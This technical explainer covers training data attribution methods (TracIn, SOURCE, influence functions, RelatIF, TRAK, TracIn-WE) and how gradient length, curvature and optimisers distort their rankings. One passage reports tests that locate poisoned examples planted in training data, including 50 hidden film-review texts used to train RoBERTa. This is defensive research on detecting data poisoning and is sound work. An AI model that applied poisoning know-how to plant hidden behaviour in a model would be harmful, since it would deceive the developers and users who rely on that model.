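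Calculating the product exactly requires keeping the weights from every training step and multiplying by a Hessian for each step. When Bae, Lin and colleagues published *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024), they knew of no exact calculation for a network with more than 300,000 weights. MAGIC has since made near-exact calculation practical for small language models.

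As a shortcut, the fast version of a method called HyDRA corrects only the query gradient. It uses the query gradient at the end of training but sets every later Hessian to zero, so the product is still the identity. Bae and colleagues tested it on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Its linear datamodeling score was 0.16, compared with 0.20 for TracInCP and 0.46 for their own method, SOURCE, which approximates the product as well as correcting the query gradient. Using the final query gradient evidently doesn't help much by itself.

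SOURCE divides the run into a few segments, for instance early, middle and late training. Within each segment it replaces the changing Hessians, gradients and learning rates by their averages. It also treats the fluctuations at different steps as independent, so that the average of a product becomes a product of averages. The long matrix product then reduces to two functions of the curvature σ, which SOURCE applies to each direction separately. For a segment with K steps and an average learning rate η, they are

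survival through the segment = exp(−ηKσ)

build-up within the segment = (1 − exp(−ηKσ)) / σ

The build-up function gives the total multiplier for pushes during a segment, allowing for how much they fade by its end. The survival function gives the fraction that remains after a later segment. SOURCE multiplies each segment's build-up by the survival through all later segments, adds up the results and takes the dot product with the final query gradient. It averages over the positions an example could have within a segment, so it doesn't need a record of when training used the example.

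If the whole 20-step run is treated as one segment, ηK is 10. The build-up function then gives 1.0 for the steep direction and 9.5 for the flat one, which matches the exact calculation. Splitting the run into two ten-step segments shows how much each half contributes to these totals. An example used only in the first half gets multipliers of about 0.007 in the steep direction and 4.6 in the flat one. An example used only in the second half gets about 1.0 and 4.9. TracIn gives 5 for each of these four multipliers.

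When there is only one segment, the result is approximately an influence function. In steep directions, the build-up function is close to 1/σ, which is what the inverse Hessian gives. In very flat directions, it levels off near ηK, because a limited number of steps can move the weights only so far. The expression 1/(σ + λ), with λ = 1/(ηK), behaves similarly. It corresponds to the standard influence function with damping, a constant added to the Hessian to make its inverse stable. People usually tune this constant by hand, but Bae and colleagues derive a value from the learning rate and the length of the run.

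| Multiplier after 20 steps | Steep direction (curvature 1) | Flat direction (curvature 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Product over all later steps | 1.0 | 9.5 |
| TracIn | 10 | 10 |
| SOURCE, one segment | 1.0 | 9.5 |
| Influence function, no damping | 1.0 | 100 |
| Influence function, damping 0.1 | 0.9 | 9.1 |

The undamped influence function is wrong here because it assumes that training has converged, and 20 steps are too few for the flat direction to converge. After 2,000 steps, its value of 100 would be right. Pruthi and colleagues objected to influence functions for this reason, since developers rarely train large networks to convergence. The objection is fair, but it doesn't justify leaving out curvature. Both methods are wrong by a factor of ten in the example, the undamped influence function in the flat direction and TracIn in the steep one.

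Dividing training into segments matters most when it has distinct stages, such as pretraining followed by fine-tuning. Influence functions cannot separate the stages, so users have to pool the data and assume that the final weights are optimal for all of it. SOURCE can score a first-stage example by how much its effect on the weights builds up during that stage and how much of that effect remains after the second.

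In practice, SOURCE uses EK-FAC to approximate the Hessians, and with six checkpoints it takes about six times as much computation as influence functions with EK-FAC. A faster variant averages the weights within each segment first, but it is usually less accurate. EK-FAC also replaces the Hessian with a version that has no negative curvature. This keeps the calculation stable, but SOURCE can then represent only pushes that fade or persist, not ones that grow. Bae and colleagues warn that the averages may be poor during large language model pretraining, when gradients and curvature can change drastically, and suggest using more segments in that case.

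### Checkpoints, momentum and Adam

TracInCP adds further errors because it samples the training run sparsely. Pruthi and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 for 270 epochs and used a checkpoint from every thirtieth epoch. The derivation assumes that training visits each image once between checkpoints, but here it visited each one 30 times, and the gradients could change over the roughly 1,500 steps involved. This hardly mattered in their mislabelling test. On MNIST, scores from every training step found wrong labels only slightly faster than scores from checkpoints. Weighting all the CIFAR-10 checkpoints equally also made little difference, although the learning rate fell by a factor of 1,000 during the run.

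TracInCP's weighting is less trustworthy for estimating the effect of removing an example. It weights checkpoints by learning rate, which usually falls during training, so early checkpoints count most. But early updates also have the most later steps over which their effects can fade. Adding more checkpoints would not supply the missing product, which represents how later steps change those effects.

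The choice of optimiser introduces a separate error. Many developers use momentum, which adds a fraction β of the previous update to each new one. Each gradient then keeps moving the weights for several steps and moves them 1/(1 − β) times as far in total, or ten times as far with the common value β = 0.9. Bae and colleagues multiply the learning rate in SOURCE by this factor. A constant factor wouldn't change the ranking in TracInCP, but it does affect the product over later steps, because a larger effective learning rate makes steep directions fade sooner.

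Adam and its variant AdamW scale each weight's updates according to the recent size of its gradients. If P is the matrix of these scaling factors, the example's push becomes ηP∇ℓ(w, z), and each later step multiplies it by I − ηPH. Even over a single step, the scaling can change the sign of a score. Suppose the training gradient is (1, 0.1) and the query gradient is (1, −1). Their dot product is 0.9, so TracIn classifies the example as a proponent. If Adam scales the second weight's updates up by a factor of 20, the product becomes 1 − 2 = −1, and the example is an opponent.

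Treating P as fixed is still a simplification, since removing an example also changes the running averages that Adam uses to calculate its scaling. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* introduces AdamW-influence, which tracks how the removal affects the weights and both of AdamW's running averages. To test it, the researchers removed an example from a single update, replayed the rest of the run, and measured the change in loss, which is exactly what the formula with the product is supposed to estimate. They compared this change with the predictions of AdamW-influence and of SGD-influence, which includes the later Hessians but assumes plain gradient descent. The models were small by 2026 standards, and all had been trained with AdamW.

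| Model and data | Learning rate | Rank correlation, SGD-influence | Rank correlation, AdamW-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Alpaca | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
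| | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

Accounting for the optimiser roughly doubled the correlation for the two language models. TracIn ignores both the optimiser and the later Hessians, so these results suggest that adding the Hessians alone would not make it reliable for such models. The corrected method also did poorly at the highest learning rates on MNIST. Its remaining error comes mainly from the first-order approximation, and it grows with the learning rate and the number of remaining steps because each step adds to it. For the fully connected network, the optimiser accounted for a larger share of the error at lower learning rates and towards the end of training.

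### When later steps hardly matter

According to the survival function, the product is safe to ignore when a push survives almost unchanged, which happens if the learning rate times the number of remaining steps times the curvature is much smaller than 1. In the 20-step example, this number is about 0.1 for the flat direction and 10 for the steep one. Ignoring later steps should therefore be fairly harmless in a short fine-tuning run at a low learning rate, or for examples near the end of a longer run. TracIn's ranking can also be right when pushes fade a lot, as long as they fade by the same factor for every training example.

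Experiments with finished models allow a direct check. People who download an open model often have only its final weights, so they can neither trace its training nor repeat it. In *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024) argue that such users should measure how sensitive the model is to an example, because they probably can't determine the example's past contribution. As their standard, they train the finished model further, both with all the data and without one example, and compare the query's loss, averaging over many random orders of the data.

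Grad-Dot and influence functions are both approximations derived from this standard. If the training gradient stays the same as the weights move, the effect of leaving out an example is proportional to Grad-Dot. If the gradient changes at a constant rate given by the Hessian, the result is an influence function with damping. The derivation gives no reason to divide by the gradients' lengths, as Grad-Cos does.

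Wei and colleagues tested these approximations on small networks trained on four tabular datasets, and on image and text classifiers. They left out each of 100 training examples in turn for the tabular datasets, and each of 50 for the classifiers, with 100 random orders for every case. They measured agreement by the cosine similarity between predicted and measured effects. Grad-Dot's agreement was among the highest at the start of further training, then declined. Agreement for the more exact influence function methods held steady or improved, but never reached Grad-Dot's peak. When they used Adam for the further training, the pattern was broadly similar, though on one dataset Grad-Dot peaked after a few epochs instead of at the start.

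Grad-Dot's decline is expected, given the missing product. The lower agreement of influence functions is harder to explain, since they include curvature. Damping may be part of the reason. Wei and colleagues used a damping value of 0.01 for two of the main influence function methods and noticed that larger values improved agreement. A rule derived by Bae and colleagues gives a value of about 3.3 for ten steps at a learning rate of 0.03, the rate used for two of the datasets. Damping that strong outweighs most of the curvature, so the influence function behaves much like Grad-Dot.

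The good agreement was also limited to tabular data. For ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 and for BERT, a language model from 2018, on the sentiment of film reviews, all methods agreed much less with further training. In the film reviews, nearly all the measured effects were close to zero, and the same two phrases had the largest effects for almost every query. Agreement with further training also doesn't carry over to retraining from scratch. On the two datasets where Wei and colleagues tried this, the gradient-based scores had almost no correlation with the effect of leaving out one example. Some of this is probably noise, since a single example makes so little difference, but it is still a reason not to treat scores from a finished model as an account of how training produced it.

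Schioppa and colleagues found a similar decline in predictive power with BERT and ResNet models, even after removing all randomness from training. They trace the decline to the first-order approximation. Two runs that differ by a small change in the loss drift apart, and eventually the derivative no longer describes the distance between them. They prove an upper bound on this drift and report that it was tight in their experiments. *Tracing Privacy Leakage of Language Models to Training Data* derives a less pessimistic bound, so how quickly predictions must fail is still in dispute.

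Short-range accuracy is enough for some purposes. Schioppa and colleagues corrected wrong predictions by taking a few extra training steps on influential examples, which requires a forecast only for those steps. Short-range accuracy can also be enough for choosing training data during a run. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* compares selection rules that score each example by its effect over a limited number of steps with rules that use its effect at the end of the run. The short-range rules often did as well or better, and the best range was longer at lower learning rates.

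## How gradient size distorts the ranking

A dot product depends on the lengths of the two vectors as well as on how closely their directions match. Write g_z for the training example's loss gradient and g_q for the query's. At any one checkpoint,

g_z · g_q = ‖g_z‖ × ‖g_q‖ × cos θ

The double bars denote a vector's length, and θ is the angle between the two gradients. The query gradient's length scales every training example's score equally, so the ranking at that checkpoint depends only on each training gradient's length and cos θ.

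Suppose the query gradient has length 1. Example C has a gradient of length 10 and a cosine of 0.2 with the query, so it scores 2.0. Example D has a gradient of length 1 and a cosine of 0.9, so it scores 0.9. Gradient tracing ranks C first, although D's gradient matches the query's direction far better.

The dot product ranks C above D, which is correct to first order for the query's loss. A step on C would lower that loss about twice as much as a step on D. But most of C's gradient is unrelated to the query. The part perpendicular to the query gradient has a length of about 9.8 and mainly changes how the model handles other inputs. Someone looking for examples related to the query would probably prefer D. The dot product also doesn't show which example's removal would change the model's behavior on the query more.

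### Why the same examples top many lists

A cosine can't exceed 1, but gradient lengths can differ by several orders of magnitude within one training set, as Hammoudeh and Lowd note in their survey. An example with a gradient of length 100 needs a cosine of only 0.01 to tie with a perfectly aligned example whose gradient has length 1. Cosines this small are common because unrelated gradients are rarely at exactly right angles. If the long gradient has a cosine of 0.03 with one query and −0.03 with another, its scores are 3 and −3. The example is then a top proponent of one query and a top opponent of the other, though it has little to do with either.

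Large gradients usually come from examples that the model gets wrong or is unsure about, such as mislabelled examples, outliers and hard cases. This helped TracInCP find wrong labels by self-influence, but it distorts the ranking when the aim is to explain a particular prediction.

Pruthi and colleagues filtered misclassified examples out of the opponents of the Azaña entry because such examples have large gradients and are strong proponents or opponents of many different queries. The text classifier was right on 95.5% of its 560,000 training texts, so the filter excluded about 25,000. They filtered the lists for an ImageNet photo classifier in the same way. This makes the lists easier to read, but they don't show what TracIn returns by itself. The filter could even hide a mislabelled training example that caused a wrong prediction.

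*RelatIF* (Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite, 2020) measured how often the same examples recur when ranked by influence functions, which are also proportional to the length of the training gradient. For each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the paper listed the five strongest proponents. Only 4,869 different training images appeared in the 50,000 places, and the model gave their labels an average probability of 0.51. On MNIST, 2,704 different training images appeared as the single strongest proponent of 10,000 test digits. The model gave their labels an average probability of only 0.17, so it misclassified most of them.

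They also give an example from a network that predicts the language a surname comes from, which correctly classified "Vasyukov" as Russian. The strongest proponents included Tokovoi, Nasikan and Bakai, Russian names in the training set that the network misclassified as Japanese. Training on them pushes the network towards "Russian", but they don't look much like the query. After the researchers corrected for each example's overall effect on the model, the top names were Gasyukov, Tsayukov and others ending in "kov".

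### Why well-learned examples disappear

The opposite error affects examples that the model has learned well. With p again the probability of the correct label, the usual loss, called cross-entropy, is L = −log p, and the negative log-odds loss is M = −log(p/(1 − p)). Their derivatives with respect to p are

dL/dp = −1/p

dM/dp = −1/p − 1/(1 − p) = −1/(p(1 − p))

By the chain rule, the gradient of each loss is its derivative times the gradient of p. Dividing one derivative by the other gives

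∇L = (1 − p) ∇M

The cross-entropy gradient is therefore the negative log-odds gradient multiplied by 1 − p. An example learned to p = 0.99 gets a weight of 0.01, and one at p = 0.5 gets a weight of 0.5, fifty times as much. A mislabelled example whose given label has p = 0.01 gets a weight of 0.99.

In logistic regression, a linear model for two classes, ∇M is the example's input vector with a plus or minus sign. Its length stays the same during training, so only 1 − p changes the gradient's length. In a deep network, ∇M can also change, but it doesn't have to vanish as p approaches 1. A language model's loss has one such term for each token (a word or piece of a word). If the model has memorised a text, every term is close to zero, and so is the text's gradient.

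The query's loss contains the same factor. This doesn't affect the ranking at a single checkpoint, but TracInCP sums over several checkpoints, and those where the model already predicts the query confidently contribute little to the sum.

Hammoudeh and Lowd call this effect the low-loss penalty in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (2022). They prove that for a model with a single output and a loss such as the logistic or squared loss, a lower loss always means a smaller gradient with respect to that output. With several classes, this ordering mostly holds.

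To demonstrate this, they trained networks to distinguish 10,000 CIFAR-10 photos of frogs and airplanes, and added 150 handwritten zeros from MNIST with the label "airplane". These networks always classified test zeros as airplanes, while networks trained without the added zeros classified them almost at random. The 150 images were clearly responsible, so an attribution method should have ranked them at the top for any test zero. TracIn, TracInCP, influence functions and representer points all failed to place them consistently in the top five, and influence functions even ranked frog photos highest. The zeros were simple and similar to one another, so the networks learned them quickly, and their losses were often several orders of magnitude below those of the photos.

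TracInCP did best of the four because it includes checkpoints from early in training, when the zeros still had substantial losses. It also beat TracIn, whose scores depend on the training order. The median loss on the zeros varied by seven orders of magnitude within the third epoch alone.

The low-loss penalty is sometimes correct. The zeros behave much like duplicates, so deleting just one has little effect and its low score is right. But adding up 150 tiny scores from the end of training can't predict the effect of deleting all 150, because the remaining zeros become harder for the model as more are deleted, and each further deletion has a larger effect.

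TRAK compares gradients of the log-odds, which don't contain the factor 1 − p, and then multiplies each training example's score by 1 − p. A well-learned example therefore still counts for less, but the comparison between gradients no longer depends on how well the model has learned the examples. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2023) note in *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models* that TRAK did better with these gradients than with loss gradients, even when the test measured changes in the loss. Replacing loss gradients with negative log-odds gradients can also help in fact tracing.

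### Answer length and noise level

The length of an answer can also affect the length of its gradient. In instruction tuning, developers train a language model on prompts paired with answers, and they often average the loss over the tokens in each answer. Suppose every token contributes a gradient of length 10, at right angles to the others. The average over n tokens then has length 10/√n, which is 10 for a one-token answer and 1 for a 100-token answer. Short answers will tend to fill both ends of the ranking, because their longer gradients turn chance alignments with the query into large positive or negative scores. If the developers sum the token losses instead, the lengths become 10 and 100, and long answers will tend to fill both ends.

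Using cosines, as LESS does, removes the effect of gradient length but can introduce a bias toward longer answers. Suppose each token's gradient also has a component of length 1 in the query's direction. Averaging over tokens leaves this shared component unchanged but shrinks the unrelated parts. With a query gradient of length 1, both answers have a dot product of 1, but the cosine is about 0.10 for the one-token answer and 0.71 for the 100-token answer. The longer answer ranks higher only because averaging shrank the unrelated part of its gradient more.

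Diffusion models have a similar problem with noise. They generate an image by starting with random noise and removing it over many steps. To train one, developers add a random amount of noise to each training image and teach the network to predict that noise. In *Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2024), Xie, Li and colleagues extended TracIn to these models and found that the amount of noise strongly affects the gradient's length. In a model trained on 10,000 paintings, the gradients were longest at high noise levels, and the same was true when the researchers varied the noise on a single painting.

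To test the effect of gradient size, the researchers took 500 paintings with scores close to zero for a randomly chosen query. They recalculated each score using the noise level that gave that painting its longest gradient. Although the paintings and the model were unchanged, the paintings rose by an average of 4,287 places out of 10,000 when ranked by the absolute size of their scores.

A high-noise step with a long gradient moves the weights further, so the gradient's length matters when measuring that step's effect. But each painting gets a new noise level every time training uses it, and these differences should largely average out over a long run. A score based on a few checkpoints includes only a few of those noise levels, so a painting can rank highly by luck. Averaging its gradient over many noise levels would reduce the role of luck without discarding the gradient's length.

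Xie and colleagues instead normalised the gradients, dividing the training gradient by its length and doing the same for the query's gradient at each noise level. They tested this on a model trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 airplanes and 200 MNIST zeros. Before normalisation, zeros often appeared among the top proponents of airplanes, so the lists contained fewer airplanes than random lists would have. After normalisation, the top proponents of airplanes were mostly airplanes.

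They also compared the top ten proponents of 16 different queries. For a model trained on photos of celebrities' faces, 31% of the entries were distinct before normalising and 96% afterwards. For the paintings, the share rose from 29% to 81%. Normalising therefore stops a few images from dominating every list, but the lower overlap isn't evidence that the new lists are right, because random lists would have almost no overlap either. The same caution applies to the counts in *RelatIF*, where the correction raised the number of different CIFAR-10 proponents from 4,869 to more than 26,000.

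### Different ways to normalise

Grad-Cos removes both gradients' lengths at a single checkpoint, which puts D above C in the example at the start of this section. Hammoudeh and Lowd apply the same idea, which they call renormalised influence, to other methods by replacing each gradient with a vector of length 1 that points the same way. Their renormalised version of TracInCP, called GAS, sums the cosines over checkpoints, weighted by the learning rate.

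They also propose normalising each layer's gradient separately. In one of their image classifiers, the first and last layers held 0.04% of the weights but accounted for more than half of the gradient's length for the queries they examined. Dividing the whole gradient by its length doesn't change this imbalance, so these two layers can still determine the ranking.

RelatIF, a modification of influence functions by Barshan and colleagues, ranks training examples by how much each could change the query's loss if reweighting it may change the model by only a small fixed amount. One version, θ-RelatIF, limits the change in the weights. It divides the influence score by the length of H⁻¹g_z, the estimated direction and relative size of the change in the weights when the example counts for more. This is equivalent to ranking examples by the cosine between that change and the query gradient. Another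 version, ℓ-RelatIF, limits the expected change in the model's losses and divides the score by the square root of the example's self-influence.

These repairs can give different results, as in the earlier two-weight model. Its curvature is 1 along the first weight and 0.01 along the second. Example X has the gradient (2, 0), example Y has (0, 1), and the query has (1, 1).

| Method | Score of X | Score of Y |
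|---|---|---|
| Influence function, no damping | 2 | 100 |
| Renormalised influence function | 1 | 100 |
| ℓ-RelatIF | 1 | 10 |
| θ-RelatIF | 1 | 1 |

Renormalising removes only the difference in gradient length, while RelatIF also removes some or all of the difference due to curvature. The plain influence function still correctly predicts the effect of removing an example when the training run is long. A method that scores X and Y equally instead measures how specific an example's effect is to the query.

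### What the repairs achieve in tests

Normalising works very well for finding planted data. In the experiment with the handwritten zeros, Hammoudeh and Lowd scored each method by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is close to 1 when the planted images fill the top of the ranking. Renormalising raised this score for every method they tried, by up to 25 times, and GAS did best. They then tested four published attacks on image, speech and text models. In the text attack, the attacker hid 50 examples among about 67,000 film-review texts used to train RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. GAS and its layerwise version found the planted examples almost perfectly in the text and speech attacks, and found most of them in the two image attacks. These tests suit normalised methods because planted examples often form a tight group that the model learns quickly.

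Removing ordinary data is a harder test. Hammoudeh and Lowd pretrained a network on eight CIFAR-10 classes and fine-tuned it on the other two. They chose test images that such networks misclassified in 10–20% of fine-tuning runs as queries. For each query, they removed the top-ranked training images, fine-tuned 20 new models and measured how often these models misclassified the query. A higher error rate means the method found more important data. Averaged over five pairs of classes, renormalised methods matched or beat the originals at every removal fraction, and the layerwise versions were usually best. This is good evidence that gradient length was partly a spurious signal for choosing groups of images to remove, although the test covers only fine-tuning and queries near the boundary between two classes.

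The retraining results in *RelatIF* are less favourable to normalising when single examples are removed. Barshan and colleagues trained a logistic regression on MNIST, removed the strongest proponent of each of 100 test digits in turn, and retrained each time with the same random seed.

| Method that chose the removed example | Average rise in the query's loss | Overall change in training losses |
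|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.0106 | 0.879 |
| θ-RelatIF | 0.0084 | 0.080 |
| ℓ-RelatIF | 0.0086 | 0.068 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.0048 | 0.044 |

The influence function's picks had slightly larger effects on the query than RelatIF's, but the standard errors were between 0.002 and 0.003, so the difference may be noise. RelatIF's side effects on other predictions were clearly smaller, by more than a factor of ten. This is an advantage for someone who wants to change one prediction and leave the others alone, but there is no sign that RelatIF helps find the example with the largest effect on the query.

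Isonuma and Titov (2024) tested cosines on whole datasets in *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models*. They pretrained a language model with 125 million parameters on eight datasets, then retrained it without each dataset in turn. They compared the measured effects with the attribution scores for three kinds of unwanted output, using datasets of equal size in one setting and different sizes in another.

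| Output and dataset sizes | Grad-Dot | Grad-Cos | TracInCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic text, equal | −0.12 | −0.05 | 0.21 |
| Gender-biased text, equal | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.08 |
| False answers, equal | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| Toxic text, different | −0.25 | −0.34 | −0.19 |
| Gender-biased text, different | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| False answers, different | −0.52 | −0.40 | 0.08 |

The numbers are correlations with the retraining results. Grad-Cos beat Grad-Dot in five of the six cases, but its correlation was still negative in three cases, so it was not useful for choosing which dataset to remove. Using several checkpoints without normalising beat Grad-Cos in four cases. With only eight datasets, these comparisons are imprecise.

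Normalising barely changed retraining scores in diffusion models. Zheng and colleagues calculated linear datamodeling scores for small image generators trained on CIFAR-10 or on two of its classes, and for Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on paintings in two styles. The table gives their results on held-out images, with gradients averaged over 100 noise levels.

| Method | Two CIFAR-10 classes | All of CIFAR-10 | Two painting styles |
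|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-Dot | 0.051 | 0.007 | 0.160 |
| Grad-Cos | 0.049 | 0.006 | 0.160 |
| TracInCP | 0.055 | 0.010 | 0.178 |
| GAS | 0.052 | 0.009 | 0.180 |
| TRAK | 0.236 | 0.136 | 0.273 |
| Renormalised influence function | 0.215 | 0.126 | 0.265 |
| RelatIF | 0.234 | 0.136 | 0.273 |

Averaging over noise levels may already have removed much of the bias that Xie and colleagues found, leaving less for normalising to correct. The results also show that a more varied and plausible list of proponents doesn't necessarily predict retraining better. The last three methods in the table all correct for correlations between gradients across the training set, and this made a far larger difference than normalising did.

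### What normalising discards

A large gradient can reflect a large real effect. Hammoudeh and Lowd stress this too, but object that existing methods give gradient length too much weight. Cosine scores ignore length, so an example whose gradient has length 0.001 throughout training can outrank one whose gradient has length 10, even though training on the first hardly moved the weights. Cosine scores also don't add up to the query's total fall in loss, so they can't be read as each example's share of it.

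Self-influence also can't reveal wrong labels under GAS, because the cosine of a gradient with itself is always 1, so every training example gets the same score. The method of Xie and colleagues avoids this because it averages over noise levels on the query side but uses a single noise level on the training side. Its self-influence scores still picked out unusual images. MNIST zeros made up 84.5% of the top 200, compared with 88% before normalising.

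Normalising the query gradient changes how much each checkpoint counts. If the model already predicts the query confidently at a checkpoint, the query gradient there is short, and GAS raises that checkpoint's weight. Hammoudeh and Lowd consider this useful because it stops one checkpoint from dominating the score. But normalising also gives more weight to periods when the query's loss was hardly changing.

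RelatIF discards the size of an example's effect on the rest of the model. A mislabelled image that distorts hundreds of predictions, including the one for the query, can therefore rank lower. Barshan and colleagues accept that someone debugging a dataset may also want the original influence scores. RelatIF also needs an inverse-Hessian calculation for every training example, whereas renormalised influence functions do not.

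Zheng and colleagues got a larger improvement by changing the function whose gradient they compared. The gradient of a diffusion model's loss contains the difference between the predicted and true noise, which shrinks as the prediction improves, much as 1 − p does in a classifier. They replaced the loss with the squared size of the predicted noise, whose gradient lacks this factor, and kept TRAK's correction for correlations. The score rose from 0.236 to 0.337 for the two CIFAR-10 classes and from 0.273 to 0.324 for the paintings. They had no theoretical explanation for the gain. The replacement changes the gradients' directions as well as their lengths, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from removing the low-loss penalty.

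## Gradient directions that most examples share

Gradients of equal length can still look alike for reasons unrelated to the query. Suppose a model has two weights. Almost every example uses the first, which could be a bias (a constant that a layer adds whatever its input is). Only the second relates to the query's topic. The query and a related training example both have the gradient (10, 1), while an unrelated training example has (10, −1).

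The dot product with the query is 100 + 1 = 101 for the related example and 100 − 1 = 99 for the unrelated one. The cosines are 1.00 and 0.98. Both methods rank the related example first, but by a small margin. If the unrelated example's gradient were 3% longer, it would have the higher dot product.

Suppose half of the training examples have one of these two gradients and half have the other. The average squared gradient is then 100 for the first weight and 1 for the second. Dividing each weight's product by that weight's average gives 100/100 + 1/1 = 2 for the related example and 100/100 − 1/1 = 0 for the unrelated one.

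The scores of 101 and 99 correctly account for loss, because a training step on either example moves the first weight in a direction that lowers the loss on the query. But after either example is deleted, all the others still push that weight the same way, so the corrected scores are a better guide to the effect of removal. They are also a better guide to relevance.

### How TRAK and influence functions correct for this

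In a real network, a shared direction usually runs across many weights, so the correction needs a matrix:

F = (1/n) Σ ∇ℓ(w, x) ∇ℓ(w, x)ᵀ, summed over all n training examples x

corrected score(z, q) = ∇ℓ(w, z) · F⁻¹ ∇ℓ(w, q)

The diagonal of F holds the average squared gradients, and the other entries show which weights tend to have large gradients on the same examples. People often call F the gradient covariance, although a covariance strictly requires subtracting the average gradient first. Plain gradient tracing does not use this matrix, because its derivation considers only how a training step immediately changes the query's loss.

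TRAK makes this correction because its leave-one-out formula for linear models contains the inverse of this kind of matrix. Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, write the simplified version as

TRAK score(z, q) = ℓ′(z) × φ(q) · (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ(z)

Here φ is the randomly projected gradient of the model's output, Φ stacks these gradients for all training examples, and ℓ′(z) is the derivative of z's loss with respect to the output. ΦᵀΦ is n times what F would be if it were computed from these gradients.

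Tong and colleagues estimate that projecting gradients from d numbers down to k multiplies an example's score on itself by about k/d, but reduces scores between unrelated examples less, multiplying them by about √(k/d). If k is a hundredth of d, the ratio between the two kinds of score falls tenfold. TRAK can still separate strong influences from weak ones, but its exact ranking may be wrong. Tong and colleagues prove their main results only for models with fewer weights than training examples, which excludes most large networks.

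Influence functions make a similar correction with the inverse Hessian. For cross-entropy loss, the Hessian is close to F when the model's probabilities match how often the labels occur. The loss then curves sharply in directions where many examples have large gradients, and later training steps undo most of a parameter change in those directions.

LESS partly corrects for the shared direction by using Adam-adjusted gradients. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* treats these as a separate alternative to raw gradients and to gradients multiplied by the inverse Hessian. Adam divides each weight's gradient by roughly the square root of its average square. In this example, that root is 10 for the first weight and 1 for the second. Scaling only the training gradients this way changes the dot products to 11 and 9, so the shared weight still dominates.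 If the shared direction ran diagonally, with gradients of (6.4, 7.8) and (7.8, 6.4), both weights would have the same average square and the scaling would not change the ranking.

### The cancellation effect

Near the end of training, loss gradients roughly add up to zero, so they can't all push a shared weight in the same direction. Some examples might have the gradient (10, 1) and others (−10, 1). For a query with gradient (10, 1), the two groups score 101 and −99, so nearly every training example becomes a strong proponent or a strong opponent.

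Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022), in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, call this the cancellation effect. They measure it for a set of weights W by comparing how hard the training examples push with how far the weights move:

C(W) = Σᵢ Gᵢ(W) / Σᵢ ‖Wᵢ₊₁ − Wᵢ‖, summed over checkpoints i

Gᵢ(W) is the learning rate times the sum of all training examples' gradient lengths for W at checkpoint i. If one step with a learning rate of 1 adds the gradients (10, 1) and (−10, 1), the first weight's gradient lengths total 20, but the gradients cancel and the weight doesn't move, so its ratio is infinite. The second weight's gradient lengths total 2 and it moves by 2, so its ratio is 1.

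Yeh and colleagues argue that weights with a high ratio contribute a lot to the scores but little to what the model learned. They expected this problem to be worst in late layers, because by then the network has reduced its input to a few features that many examples share. Many researchers calculate scores from the last layer alone to save computation. In a small convolutional network that sorts news articles into four topics, the average cosine similarity between two examples' gradients was 0.035 in the first layer, 0.075 in the second, 0.21 in the third and 0.23 in the last.

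Biases were an extreme case. The network had only 102 of them and about 21,000 other weights outside the word embeddings (the vectors that represent each word). The biases had a larger total gradient than these other weights but moved only about a sixth as far during training. Their cancellation ratio was 16,789, compared with 2,555 for the other weights.

To test whether this matters, the researchers removed a query's top-ranked proponents or opponents, retrained, and measured the change in the probability of the correct label. When the TracIn score included the biases, removing proponents lowered this probability by 0.036 on average, and removing opponents raised it by 0.011. When the score left the biases out, the average drop was 0.065 and the average rise was 0.046. The researchers then compared layers, without biases.

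| Layers used for the score | Cancellation ratio | Change after removing proponents | Change after removing opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,863 | −0.077 | 0.045 |
| Second | 2,019 | −0.075 | 0.022 |
| Third | 3,126 | 0.012 | 0.006 |
| Last | 2,966 | −0.016 | −0.032 |
| All | 2,368 | −0.065 | 0.046 |

The early layers did much better than the late ones, but four layers of one network can't show that cancellation was the reason. The layers also differ in depth, size and how similar their gradients are across examples.

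### TracIn on word embeddings

Yeh and colleagues therefore proposed TracIn-WE, which uses only the word embeddings. A text has a gradient only for the embeddings of words it contains, so only words that appear in both the training text and the query contribute to the score. The score is the sum, over these shared words, of the dot product of the two texts' gradients for that word's embedding.

This does more than match words, because the gradient reaches the embedding through all the later layers and depends on context. In a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, "not" contributed 0.34 for two sentence pairs that had the same label and both used it as a plain negation. It contributed −0.12 when the labels differed, and −0.05 when one of the texts used it in "not only".

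The main tests used BERT and RoBERTa. For each query, the researchers removed different numbers of proponents, retrained the model ten times for each number, and averaged the change in the probability of the correct label. They also replaced the last layer's similarity measure with TF-IDF, which scores word overlap and gives rare words more weight.

| Task and model | Last layer | TF-IDF | Word embeddings |
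|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments, BERT | −0.013 | −0.067 | −0.100 |
| News topics, BERT | −0.021 | −0.090 | −0.166 |
| Sentence entailment, BERT | 0.006 | −0.004 | −0.198 |
| Toxic comments, RoBERTa | 0.001 | −0.001 | −0.030 |

The entailment figure for word embeddings comes from a shortened version that keeps only the ten words with the largest gradients in each text. The advantage over the last layer is very large for BERT. For RoBERTa it is less certain, because the standard deviation of the last result was 0.015. Word overlap evidently explains part of the gain on the first two tasks but almost none of it on entailment.

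The researchers also tried to correct misclassified comments by removing 50 opponents and retraining. This worked 73% of the time with word embeddings and 33% of the time with last-layer influence functions. Retraining without removing anything corrected 30%, so the last-layer method was hardly better than retraining alone.

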